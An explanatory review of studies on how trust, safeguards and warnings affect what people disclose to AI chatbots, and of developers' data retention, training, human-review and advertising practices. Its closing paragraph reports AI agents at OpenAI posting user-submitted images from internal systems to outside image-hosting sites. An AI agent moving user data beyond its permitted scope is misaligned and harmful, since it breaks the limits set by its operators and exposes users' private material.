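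However, people may choose an assistant because they already trust it. Several participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* said they had picked Claude over ChatGPT because of the privacy protections its maker, Anthropic, promised at the time. Zou acknowledges that the survey cannot separate these explanations. A ranking also shows only which company people trust more, so someone who distrusts all of them can still put one first.

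People who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT tended to trust Claude more, but Claude users were less likely to make it their main assistant. About 34% of respondents had used Claude in the past month and 7% used it for most of their tasks, or roughly one in five of its users. The figures for ChatGPT were 86% and 58%, or about two in three. Habit, price and the kinds of task people had probably mattered more than trust in which assistant they relied on most.

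Zou writes that trust shapes how much people are willing to share, but does not report a test of this. The survey did not measure disclosure, and the published regression coefficients do not include one for trust, so the study cannot show whether people share more with an assistant they trust.

### What people would pay for privacy

Zou also ran an experiment to estimate how much people would pay for privacy. Each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option to reject both. The plans differed in their monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company used conversations for training, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou varied these features independently and at random, so their effects can be separated.

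The analysis gives each plan a score:

score = a × (human review) + b × (training) + c × (sponsored answers) + d × (price)

People are more likely to choose a plan the higher it scores compared with the alternative. The letters are weights estimated from people's choices. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight for price gives the difference in monthly price that would offset that feature.

| Feature people wanted to avoid | Value of avoiding it, per month | Share of choices in which it was the main reason |
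|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |

For example, suppose one plan costs $20 and allows human review, while another costs $30 and does not. Since the extra $10 is less than $11.20, the model predicts that slightly more than half of people would choose the more expensive plan. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%.

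People's concern did predict their choices here. The most concerned respondents valued avoiding human review at more than $15 a month and avoiding training at almost $7, more than twice the average. The value of avoiding human review also rose with the sensitivity of the task, from $9.45 for the least sensitive to $15.24 for the most, and the value of avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35. These results are evidence against the idea that stated concern has no bearing on people's choices, and they conflict with Zou's own emphasis on knowledge.

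Nobody in the experiment paid anything, though, and Zou describes the figures as relative values rather than market prices. The plans set out the privacy terms side by side, as in Egelman's smartphone experiment. Real services rarely do this, and it probably makes people more willing to pay. Zou's figures also leave out the choices in which people rejected both plans, so they do not reflect people who were put off entirely. Respondents' main reason for declining to use AI for personal advice was worry about how companies would use their data, while their main reason for declining to use it for companionship was distrust.

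People put a low value on avoiding training, which agrees with Malki's finding that training worried people less than any other use of their data. In that survey, 25% were quite or very concerned about a company's staff reading their chats, compared with 9% for training. Both results suggest that people care more about who reads their conversations than about whether a model learns from them. They may also worry less about training because they don't understand it. Many of Malki's participants did not realise that a model can retain what it learns from their chats.

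It is also unclear who people thought would read their conversations when they paid to avoid human review. Zou suggests an employer, a contractor or a government official, but the plans varied only in whether humans reviewed conversations. People might accept a technician checking anonymous chats for errors but object strongly to their boss reading them. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran and colleagues (2025) asked people about more specific uses of their chat histories.

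## What happens when experiments change the recipient, the safeguards or the risk?

Zou randomly varied the terms of a subscription. In other experiments with AI systems, researchers have varied who receives the data, how well it is protected, how likely a leak is and what users know about these conditions.

### Passing chats on to somebody else

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* reports an experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users. Tran and colleagues showed each of them 30 short scenarios in which a third party had received their ChatGPT conversations. Participants rated how appropriate this was and how much it would concern them, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

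Software randomly chose seven details of each scenario: the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose, which conversations the recipient got, what the user knew about the data collection, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether anyone had removed identifying details. The recipients included a hospital, a big technology company, an insurer, a government agency and university researchers.

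Participants disliked most of what they read. On average, they rated appropriateness at 37.6 and concern at 67.3. The table shows how some details changed the ratings.

| Change to the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User never told about the collection, instead of asked for consent in advance | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User told about the collection, instead of asked for consent in advance | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
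| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Identifying details not removed | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Technology company instead of hospital | +1.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Purpose is personalised advertising instead of better AI products | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |

The safeguards changed people's judgments only slightly. A scenario in which a hospital received the chats to improve people's experience of AI scored about 41 for appropriateness with all three safeguards, and would have scored about 34 without them. People therefore tended to think it inappropriate to pass on their chats even with every safeguard.

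The recipient made no detectable difference. The 95% range for a technology company compared with a hospital was about −0.9 to 3.4 points out of 100, so any advantage for the hospital was probably less than one point. Charities and universities did no better. The kind of conversation made no clear difference either, even when it was about health.

In Tran and colleagues' estimates, people who had only been told about the collection gave almost the same ratings as people whose consent had been sought. This suggests that what mattered was whether the user knew, which differs slightly from Tran and colleagues' conclusion that people most want to be asked in advance. The scenarios also didn't specify whether the user had agreed when asked for consent. The effect of anonymisation is less certain than the published p-value of below 0.001 suggests, since an estimate of −1.36 with a standard error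 of 0.58 gives a p-value of about 0.02.

People may have seen both the hospital and the technology company as outsiders, since there is no norm that hospitals should have someone's ChatGPT history. A hospital that obtains it is not in the position of a doctor listening to a patient, so contextual integrity does not necessarily predict that the hospital would score better than the company.

Participants may also have skimmed the scenarios. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues made people spend at least five seconds on each one. The survey then took noticeably longer, which suggests that many people had been reading faster than that. The researchers later dropped the rule. The recipient, country and purpose were all in the opening sentence, while each safeguard had its own short sentence, so people who skimmed were more likely to notice the safeguards.

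The scenarios also begin after the user has told ChatGPT about the illness or the debt, so participants judge only whether somebody else may have the record. That is a different decision from what to type. A person might object equally to a hospital and a technology company obtaining their chats, and still tell a hospital's chatbot far more than a technology company's. The experiment is good evidence about which later uses people accept, but it provides little evidence on whether trust in the provider makes them disclose more.

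### Worried people rated the same scenarios more harshly

Tran and colleagues also asked about general attitudes before showing the scenarios. People who were more worried about their ChatGPT conversations rated the scenarios as less appropriate, by 0.19 points for each extra point of worry on a 100-point scale. People who trusted websites more rated them as more appropriate, by 0.22 points for each extra point of trust.

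Those figures look tiny, but people differed a lot in their attitudes. Someone one standard deviation more worried than average rated the scenarios about 5.3 points lower, and someone one standard deviation more trusting rated them about 5.4 points higher. Concern and trust therefore predicted these judgments about equally well, and either difference is larger than the effect of any single safeguard. However, unlike the safeguards, concern and trust were not assigned at random, and participants used the same kind of scale for attitudes and ratings.

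Tran and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings when nobody had asked for their consent. They had expected a larger drop among worried people, but it was about the same for everyone. Worried people gave lower ratings throughout.

About 47% of participants said they had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, 35% had discussed their finances with it and 27% had used it for mental health support, while 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. This is another gap between overall concern and overall disclosure, and the researchers did not test whether participants who worried more discussed these subjects less.

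### Giving an assistant access to email and devices

An AI agent, meaning an assistant that carries out tasks for its user, may need access to the user's email, search history or phone. Tran and colleagues asked participants whether they would allow this in return for more personalized answers, and separately in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

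| Access to | For more personal answers | For a $200-a-month subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |

Participants were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history, which it already had, but most were unwilling to give it access to their email. This fits contextual integrity better than the hospital result does, because the recipient stayed the same and people's answers depended on where the information came from.

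The privacy calculus predicts that a bigger reward will produce more sharing. The subscription raised willingness to share email by only 8 points and barely changed the answers about search history. But the subscription was a poor test, because the offer was hypothetical and many people had no use for the product. Only about 15% of respondents paid for ChatGPT. The abstract's claim that respondents "uniformly rejected" sharing personal data for better services overstates the result. The answers about sharing email in return for the subscription had a standard deviation of 32, so a fair number of people must have been open to it.

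### When people do not know how likely a leak is

Tran's participants judged imaginary events, whereas the 610 people in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) made choices that affected their pay. In a mock online shop, they chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised basket worth 35, with 50 coins worth a dollar. To get the personalised basket, they had to submit three personal characteristics to the AI.

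For some participants, using the AI created a chance that their data would leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge them 30 coins more for another product. Others submitted the same kind of data but faced a lottery that might impose a 30-coin surcharge, with no leak. The money at stake was identical, so any difference between these groups reflects a dislike of leaks themselves.

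Erlei and colleagues also varied what people knew about the odds of the extra charge. Half of the participants knew that the chance was 30%, a situation economists call *risk*. The others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, which economists call *ambiguity*. The table shows the share of each group that used the AI.

| Chance of the extra charge | Lottery, no leak | Leak of preferences | Leak of age, gender and income |
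|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 30% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Somewhere between 10% and 50% | 56% | 42% | 34% |

The preference data covered people's attitudes to risk, waiting for money and sharing it with others. When the probability of a leak was known, the threat had no detectable effect. When it was vague, the threat lowered use of the AI by 14 percentage points for preferences and 22 for demographic details. The difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

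A general dislike of vague odds cannot explain this, because the lottery group faced the same vagueness and used the AI slightly more often. Erlei and colleagues suggest that vague odds made people pessimistic. With a 30% chance of losing 30 coins, the AI basket was worth 26 coins on average, 6 more than the standard one, so someone who disliked leaks a little might still take it. But someone who assumed a 50% chance would expect only 20 coins from it, the same as from the standard basket, and even a slight dislike of leaks would lead them to choose the standard one.

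This explanation is plausible but incomplete. About half the participants turned down the AI even when no leak was possible, presumably because they disliked gambling. Many others must have been close to turning it down, so a slight dislike of leaks should also have swayed some of them when the odds were known. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a fall of up to 12 points.

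The contrast between known and vague odds is also less certain than the separate results suggest. Assuming the three groups with known odds used the AI at the same rate, the leak threat lowered use by about 18 points more under vague odds than under known ones. The standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so it only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the difference comes from the unusually high rate in the lottery group.

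The experiment is still some of the best evidence that the risk of misuse affects what people do, rather than what they say. Real services almost never tell users the chance of a leak, so the vague condition is closer to ordinary life. However, the average stake was tiny (the 6-coin advantage was worth 12 cents), and participants had already given the same facts to the researchers. A pricing algorithm learning someone's age is also a much milder threat than a stranger reading their messages.

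### Would people pay for a guarantee?

For a second round, Erlei and colleagues offered participants a privacy label that guaranteed their data would not leak. Participants bid between 0 and 30 coins, and a computer drew a random price from the same range. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the label is worth to them.

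The label could never be worth more than 15 coins, because the AI basket was worth only 15 coins more than the standard one. People who had used the AI in the first round bid an average of 17.7 coins, and people who had avoided it bid 13.6. Theory predicts the opposite, because the AI users had shown that they minded the risk less. People who knew the chance of a loss was 30% faced an average loss of only 9 coins, yet the AI users among them bid 17.3.

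Erlei and colleagues read these bids as strong demand for verified privacy protection, but the lottery groups, who bid to avoid a surcharge unrelated to privacy, offered about as much as the groups facing leaks. People seem to have been paying for certainty. The average bid was also close to 15, the middle of the permitted range, where people often settle when they are unsure what something is worth.

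People's revised bids are better evidence of a demand for privacy. After learning that their data had leaked, participants raised their bids by an average of 3.65 coins for preference data and 2.86 for demographic data. Those who lost the lottery lowered theirs by 0.23. An actual leak therefore bothered people more than a lottery loss that cost them the same amount.

Even so, people whose data had leaked were much more likely to use the AI in the second round. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these people may have become used to leaks or resigned to them. A simpler explanation is that only people who chose the AI in the first round could suffer a leak, so this group consisted of people who liked using it. The published analysis does not control for first-round choice.

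### Information can raise sharing or lower it

In a field experiment with 151 people and an AI system for personal use, Mihale-Wilson, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Building Trust in AI Systems*) found that participants who were told how the system collected and processed data were more willing to share data with it, including fairly sensitive data. A long privacy policy worked as well as a short, more readable one.

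Long policies are hard to read, and only about a quarter of Malki's British users had read the privacy policy of the assistant they used. If a long policy reassures people as much as a short one, they may be responding to its mere presence, which would resemble the effect of the irrelevant reassurance in the MIT experiment. They may also have read the policy and liked it. The experiment comparing the two formats split only 151 participants between its groups, too few to detect a modest difference.

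Information about what can go wrong has the opposite effect. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to one of five versions of a study about using AI for health information. One group saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. The other four read cards describing particular risks, each with an example conversation. The cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of why the risks arise. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

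The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a fall of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones, but the explanations had no clear effect. The trust score was the average agreement with 11 statements, including two about disclosure, one on giving an AI assistant one's name, address and phone number and one on sharing the details of a health problem. Agreement with these two statements also fell significantly.

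Detailed warnings made people say they would share less. But many of the cards dealt with wrong or misleading answers, and people have less reason to describe their symptoms to a system they expect to get things wrong. Some participants also drew conclusions about privacy that the cards were not meant to suggest. After seeing an example in which the AI mentioned a user's age, one participant inferred that the AI was secretly collecting data.

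Warnings had the greatest effect on people who knew least about how language models work, who had also trusted the models most beforehand. But participants were still more comfortable using a chatbot than searching the web for emotional companionship, whatever they had read. People tend to reveal a great deal in such conversations, so a warning that lowers overall trust may have little effect where disclosure is most intimate. Participants answered the questions soon after reading the cards, and nobody checked whether they later told a chatbot less.

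Zhou's results and Mihale-Wilson's do not contradict each other, since one team described a system's data practices and the other described its failings. Together with the leak experiment, they suggest that people respond to what they believe about a system. But those beliefs can change even when the data is just as safe as before. In the leak experiment, the midpoint of the vague range was the same 30% that the other participants knew about.

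### A human, a transparent AI or an opaque one

The sleep-app experiment by Rosenberger and colleagues varied who or what processed the data. One group saw a picture of a medical expert, another saw a decision tree whose steps anyone could follow, and the third saw a neural network. Because people had tended to prefer human providers to algorithms in health care, the researchers expected participants to share more with the human expert than with either AI, and more with the transparent decision tree than with the opaque neural network.

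Participants rated the opaque AI as less transparent (3.92 out of 7) than the human (5.41) or the transparent AI (5.19). But their average willingness to share did not differ significantly between the human (5.85), the transparent AI (5.82) and the opaque AI (6.02).

*Understanding Data-Sharing with AI Systems* (Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues, 2026), a journal article on the experiment, also reports what people actually shared. Sharing was high in every group. Trust in AI predicted willingness to share, but the processor made little difference to what people actually shared. The researchers see this as a privacy paradox. They argue that people decide quickly and intuitively when asked for data, but think more carefully when asked how willing they would be to give it.

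That may be true, but high sharing in every group is not enough to show it. Participants had also said they were very willing to share, so most of them did roughly what they said. When nearly everybody shares, as in the German encryption experiment, neither trust nor concern can predict much about who will. The app was also fictional, so people may have judged the researchers running the study rather than the expert or the AI described.

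The journal article concludes that transparency helps only when people already trust AI. But participants answered the trust questions after reading about the processor, so the experiment cannot establish that they trusted AI beforehand.

### The same model under a university's name

Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, compared two providers that people actually used. The first was a German university, which had launched its own chatbot in late 2024 with its logo and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default. The second was ChatGPT, which ran on the same model at the time. Of the 526 students and staff who answered the survey, 116 regularly used both chatbots and rated each one.

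On five-point scales, these users trusted the university's chatbot more than ChatGPT (3.60 against 3.08) and had fewer privacy concerns about it (2.38 against 3.61, a gap of more than a standard deviation). They also thought it made things up less often, although it got 25 of 50 test questions wrong and ChatGPT got 19 wrong. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the university's chatbot was more accurate.

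Hannig and colleagues did not randomise the provider; people chose which chatbots to use. The university's chatbot also had different safeguards from ChatGPT. It did not allow training on conversations, processed data within the European Union, and could be reached only through the university's network. Users may have been responding to these safeguards, to the university's name or to both. Everyone rated the university's chatbot first, which could have affected the ratings of ChatGPT. The researchers say their results cannot be read as causal.

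If the safeguards had produced the gap, we would expect it to be larger among people who knew more about the university's system, but the researchers gave everyone a short quiz about the system and found no such pattern. Nor did they find a larger gap among people who trusted the university more, as we would expect if its reputation were the cause. Those people trusted both chatbots more. With 116 people, both tests could have missed a moderate effect.

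The trust gap also disappeared when Hannig and colleagues compared people who used only the university's chatbot with people who used only ChatGPT, though the privacy gap remained. People who use a single chatbot may have picked one they trust.

The survey did not ask what people told either chatbot. The 116 people who used both reported using ChatGPT more often, despite worrying about it more. They used ChatGPT for private as well as academic purposes, but used the university's chatbot almost entirely for study and work. So they probably shared more about their private lives with ChatGPT, the chatbot they trusted less. This is only weak evidence against trust as a general predictor of sharing, because people had an obvious reason to keep personal matters off a system run by their university or employer.

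### Do any of these results show an effect of trust?

None of these experiments shows that trust in the provider causes people to share more. To show that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to conditions that raise or lower trust, keep the data practices and the usefulness of the service the same, and record what people disclose. The sleep-app experiment, like the surveys, measured trust but did not manipulate it.

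The experiment by Tran and colleagues came closest to varying how trustworthy the recipient was, because it randomly assigned the recipient to be a hospital, an insurer or a technology company. People presumably trust these to different degrees, yet the ratings were the same for all three. This is modest evidence that trust in the recipient matters little when people pass on old chats, but it doesn't show whom they confide in.

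The warnings that Zhou and colleagues assigned at random lowered both trust and stated willingness to share. But the researchers counted willingness to share as part of trust, so the result cannot show that one caused the other. The warnings could also have reduced willingness directly, by making people think of harms they had not considered. The study by Mihale-Wilson and colleagues has a similar problem, because they treated disclosure as a sign of trust. Someone who shares more after reading a privacy policy may trust the company more, or may have learned that the data is less exposed than they feared.

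The evidence on safeguards and information is stronger because researchers assigned these at random. Telling people about data collection and removing identifying details made later uses of chats somewhat more acceptable to them. The threat of a leak made people less likely to use a personalised AI when they didn't know the odds. That experiment recorded real choices with small real payments. Information about data handling raised willingness to share and warnings about AI's failings lowered it, though both results rely on what people said they would do.

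Safeguards may still work partly through trust. Erlei and colleagues asked people how betrayed they would feel after a leak and after losing the lottery, and ratings for the leak were about a point higher on a five-point scale. People who expected to feel more betrayed by a leak were also less likely to have used the AI. But they answered after choosing whether to use it, so some may have described a leak as a betrayal to explain why they had avoided the AI.

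A university with its own chatbot could run a cleaner test by giving students the same system and privacy terms, showing half of them the university's logo and the other half a commercial brand, and comparing what the two groups typed. Besides differing in trust, students might expect better answers from one name than the other, so the researchers would also need to ask about expected quality before the first message.

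## What changes when the provider is a frontier AI developer?

Travel apps and ride-sharing services each serve one purpose. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) offers one assistant for almost any task and may use the conversations to build its next model. Users have to trust the company with more, so the weak link between trust and intended use in the British transport survey may not hold for assistants.

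The table compares a MaaS operator such as Whim with a developer that offers a consumer assistant.

| | Transport operator | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| What people give | Payment details, addresses, journeys, sometimes a driving licence | Anything they type, say or upload, plus data from services they connect |
| How far the purpose is fixed in advance | Mostly: planning, booking and paying for travel | Loosely: answering questions, but also improving models, research and, on some plans, choosing adverts |
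| What someone could infer | Home, workplace, routines, sometimes an illness | Health, money, beliefs and relationships, often with the reasons behind them |
| Who may read it | Staff, and the firms that run the vehicles and payments | Staff, safety reviewers and contractors who rate the assistant's answers |
| How easily a user can leave | Easily where there is other transport, hardly at all where one firm runs the only buses | Easily, since rivals are a click away, but a trained model keeps what it learned |
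| What a user can check | Whether the ticket worked and the charge was right | Whether the answer seemed useful |

The operator is not better than the AI developer in every row. A traveller cannot check whether the app sells location data, and residents of a town with one bus company have less choice than people choosing an AI assistant. The biggest differences are in what people share and how far the purpose of that data is fixed. Someone who reads a description of a travel app can guess most of what the company needs their data for.

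In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compares a chat with a web search to show how much more people may reveal to a chatbot. A person who searches for "symptoms headache nausea" reveals a topic. The same person might tell a chatbot that the headaches have lasted three weeks, that they are terrified, that they have hidden this from a wife who is already worried about her mother's diagnosis, and that they can't afford a specialist until next month. Speaking to an assistant reveals still more, because a recording captures hesitation and stress and may pick up other people in the room.

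### What happens to a consumer chat

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 documents from six American developers, mostly in their May 2025 versions. Christakis compared the policies, help pages and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. Both studies cover what companies publish, and the researchers could not check what the companies do with the data. OpenAI and Anthropic have since revised their terms, so the table uses OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), which lists changes up to 8 July, for those two companies.

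| Assistant | Training on consumer chats | How to refuse | How long the company keeps chats | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Account setting or Temporary Chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | May 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, if the user allows it | Account setting | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training | July 2026 |
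| Gemini (Google) | Yes, by default | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default, three years for chats that people have reviewed | February 2026 (retention periods May 2025) |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes, by default | Opt-out available | Not indefinitely | May 2025 |
| Meta AI | Possibly | No clear route | No fixed limit | May 2025 |
| Nova (Amazon) | An on-screen notice allows it | No clear route | Indefinitely | May 2025 |

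Grok and DeepSeek also trained on consumer chats by default in February 2026, according to Christakis.

Three of the six developers studied by King and colleagues kept chats indefinitely as a general practice, though all six appeared to keep at least some, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. OpenAI removes a deleted conversation within 30 days, unless it needs the conversation for legal or security reasons, or the user allows training and OpenAI has already de-identified the conversation and separated it from their account. Someone who deletes a ChatGPT conversation months after having it may therefore be too late to remove every copy. Most of the British users surveyed by Malki and colleagues thought that deletion was immediate and permanent.

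Christakis found that all five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations, and that only Gemini's interface prominently warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real prompts. The contractors sometimes read whole conversations. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

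Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. King and colleagues cite a similar report about Meta, whose contractors said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown. Zou's respondents would have paid most to avoid this use of chats.

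Opting out of training is harder than it looks. Turning off "Keep Activity" in Gemini generally stops Google from saving chats, so users who opt out also lose the ability to resume old conversations. This trade-off may explain why King and colleagues say in one passage that Google offers no clear way to opt out, but list an opt-out in another. Christakis found that with at least two of the other assistants, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down once overrides the user's opt-out for that whole conversation, without warning.

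Of the six American developers, only Microsoft stated that it removes names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. This helps less than it sounds, because a chat can still identify someone through the events it describes, and Zaman and Garimella's donors revealed a good deal about themselves without describing themselves.

**Memory.** Four of the six American developers offered assistants that carried details from one chat to the next, and Microsoft and OpenAI had this on by default. According to an OpenAI help page, users can tell ChatGPT not to mention something again, which changes how it personalises replies but does not delete the underlying chat. If ChatGPT stops mentioning something, a user could easily assume the information has been deleted.

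**Advertising.** In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for adult users in the United States on its Free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. Personalised adverts are on by default. Christakis notes that if memory is also on, the system uses past chats and saved memories to choose them. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), the 30 April policy was the first in which OpenAI explicitly stated that it receives purchase data from advertisers. OpenAI also shares limited information with marketing partners to promote its own services on other sites.

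Search Engine Land's *OpenAI updates privacy policy as ads expand in ChatGPT* stresses that advertisers never receive the chats. This protects users, but many would still object to having their chats used to choose adverts. A person who describes a debt may see an advert chosen because of it, even though no lender has read the message. In terms of contextual integrity, the information goes to the same recipient but on different terms. Anthropic stated in July 2026 that Claude remained ad-free, and the head of Google DeepMind said at Davos that there were "no plans whatsoever" for adverts in Gemini.

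A court can also override a provider's promise to delete chats. In 2025 a court hearing a lawsuit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats indefinitely, including deleted ones. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not Enterprise or Edu, and the company's obligation ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to store a limited set of chats from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access. In October it said it would not hand these over "at this time". OpenAI fought the order, so users were not wrong to trust its intentions, but those intentions did not determine what happened to their deleted chats.

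### Promises about uses that nobody has decided yet

Under the data protection principle of *purpose limitation*, a company should use data only for the purpose for which it collected it. King and colleagues argue that this principle is underdeveloped for language models. OpenAI's stated purposes include improving and developing its services, which covers products that do not exist yet. Someone who trusted ChatGPT with details of their debts in 2025, when the service had no adverts, was also trusting OpenAI to make good decisions about uses it had not yet announced.

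Anthropic and OpenAI revise their privacy policies often. Anthropic's change log lists seven sets of changes between December 2024 and July 2026. Most were minor, but the log also includes the switch to training on consumer chats, and the July 2026 version adds details about what Claude shares with other services when it carries out tasks for a user. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) calls that version the most substantive revision since September 2025. OpenAI published two versions of its US policy in less than three weeks, on 30 April and 18 May 2026. A user who read either company's policy carefully when signing up would need to keep rereading it to stay up to date.

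The length of storage matters for the same reason. Suppose, purely for illustration, that any stored chat has a 2% chance each year of reaching someone it shouldn't, through a breach, a mistake or a legal demand. The risk over a period of t years is then

1 − 0.98^t

If a company keeps a chat for 30 days, t is about 0.08 and the risk is 0.17%. If it keeps the chat for five years, the risk is 9.6%, nearly 60 times as high. A Claude user who agrees to let models train on their chats also accepts the longer period. Users can end that period early by deleting a conversation, but they have to remember to do it.

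Users also cannot see whether a company keeps its promises. King and colleagues note that it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of any one piece of training data on a model. If a company trained on the chats of someone who had opted out, the assistant's behaviour probably wouldn't reveal it. The public learned about OpenAI's contractors from leaked documents. Trusting a developer therefore includes trusting it to find and admit its own mistakes.

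Asking the assistant does not solve this. Christakis asked all five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would reach other users. They all called the risk very low or extremely low, but then recommended precautions such as giving the idea a code name or moving the work to a model on one's own computer. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, a shorter account of the research, Christakis treats these replies as an admission of the gap between expected and actual confidentiality. But a chatbot has no special knowledge of how its developer handles data. Its advice probably repeats the caution found in public writing on the subject, so it is weak evidence of the actual risk.

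Business customers need less of this kind of trust. King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude business customers' data from training by default, so a company gets by contract a protection that its employees must find in a settings menu when they use an assistant at home. This difference also counts against the idea that a useful assistant requires training on customers' chats.

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for health and similar subjects, in which the provider would not train on conversations, show adverts or let staff routinely read chats. Encryption and access controls would enforce some of these limits, giving consumers more than a promise. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests on servers designed so that even Apple cannot see the data, suggests that part of this is feasible. People would still have to believe the label, so Christakis wants independent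 checks. The MIT students gave up data after reading irrelevant reassurance, and the word "sealed" might likewise make people confide more. Without checks, a company could then profit from the word without doing the engineering.

### How far people trust these companies

Christakis concludes that no large, nationally representative study has directly measured what chatbot users believe happens to their conversations. Two large American surveys from 2024, both cited in that paper, come fairly close. In a Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 adults, 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information, fewer than 29% accepted its use for training, and 5% accepted selling or sharing it for purposes such as targeted advertising. In a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 consumers, 62% of those who used generative AI said they would talk to a chatbot about their own medical issues.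 Respondents also named privacy and security as the main condition for trusting the technology.

These figures don't necessarily show a privacy paradox, because someone can want advice about a rash and also want the company to delete the conversation afterwards. One survey sampled the general public and the other sampled people who already used generative AI. Even if the same people had answered both, as few as 7% could have held both views (45 + 62 − 100).

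The Consumer Reports figure on training seems to conflict with the British survey by Malki and colleagues, in which three-quarters of assistant users had little or no concern about training. Two differences probably explain this. Consumer Reports asked what companies should be allowed to do, and people can disapprove of a practice without worrying much about it. It also included people who did not use chatbots, some of whom may have avoided them because of concerns about training.

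More recent surveys point to low trust, though none used a large national sample. The American users Gumusel surveyed had little confidence in how chatbots handle data, and only a little over a third of Zou's respondents trusted AI in general. Christakis writes that trust in providers' handling of data is, if anything, declining. That may be true, but each survey cited for it was conducted only once, so none can show a decline.

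People distinguish between named developers, as Zou's trust rankings showed, but it is less clear whether the rankings match how the companies behave. King and colleagues found that only Microsoft described how it strips personal details from chats, yet Zou's respondents ranked Microsoft's assistant below Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Perhaps few of them knew about that practice. People may also be judging a company's whole reputation, which Microsoft has built over decades, rather than its terms for a chatbot.

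### What users did when terms changed or chats got out

Anthropic's 2025 policy change could have been the best available measure of how much people care about their chats being used for training. Until that September, the company trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users saw a pop-up asking whether to allow training and had until 8 October to decide. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. The change applied only to new or resumed chats.

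King and colleagues describe this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, and Anthropic describes it as giving users a choice. Anthropic's description leaves out that training is now the default, when it used to be an exception that users had to request. But "opt-out" doesn't convey that every user was asked, whereas most of Malki's participants did not know such a choice existed.

Anthropic does not appear to have published how many people refused, or how many stopped using Claude. In Malki's study, 7% of participants had opted out of training, but that figure is a poor guide because hardly any participants had been asked directly. A much higher share would suggest that people protect themselves when a company asks them, while a similar share would suggest that few people mind or that they click past pop-ups. People like those in *Engagement-Optimized Care* who had picked Claude for its privacy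 promises may have had the most reason to object, because Anthropic then changed the policy they had trusted.

In 2025 some ChatGPT users found that conversations they had shared by link were turning up in Google searches, because OpenAI had made shared chats available for search engines to index. Someone who sends a friend a link to a chat about a difficult boss expects one reader, so indexing the chat takes the information out of the setting in which the person gave it. King and colleagues found that Amazon's Nova also made shared chats available for indexing, with the user's name removed. OpenAI withdrew the feature after a public backlash, but nobody seems to have measured whether users then shared fewer links or confided less.

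In September 2026, it came to light that some of OpenAI's AI agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). In 53 instances, the agents took images that people had put into ChatGPT and posted them to image-hosting sites, at links that were not publicly listed. OpenAI had most of the images taken down and was still trying to remove the rest. The company declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

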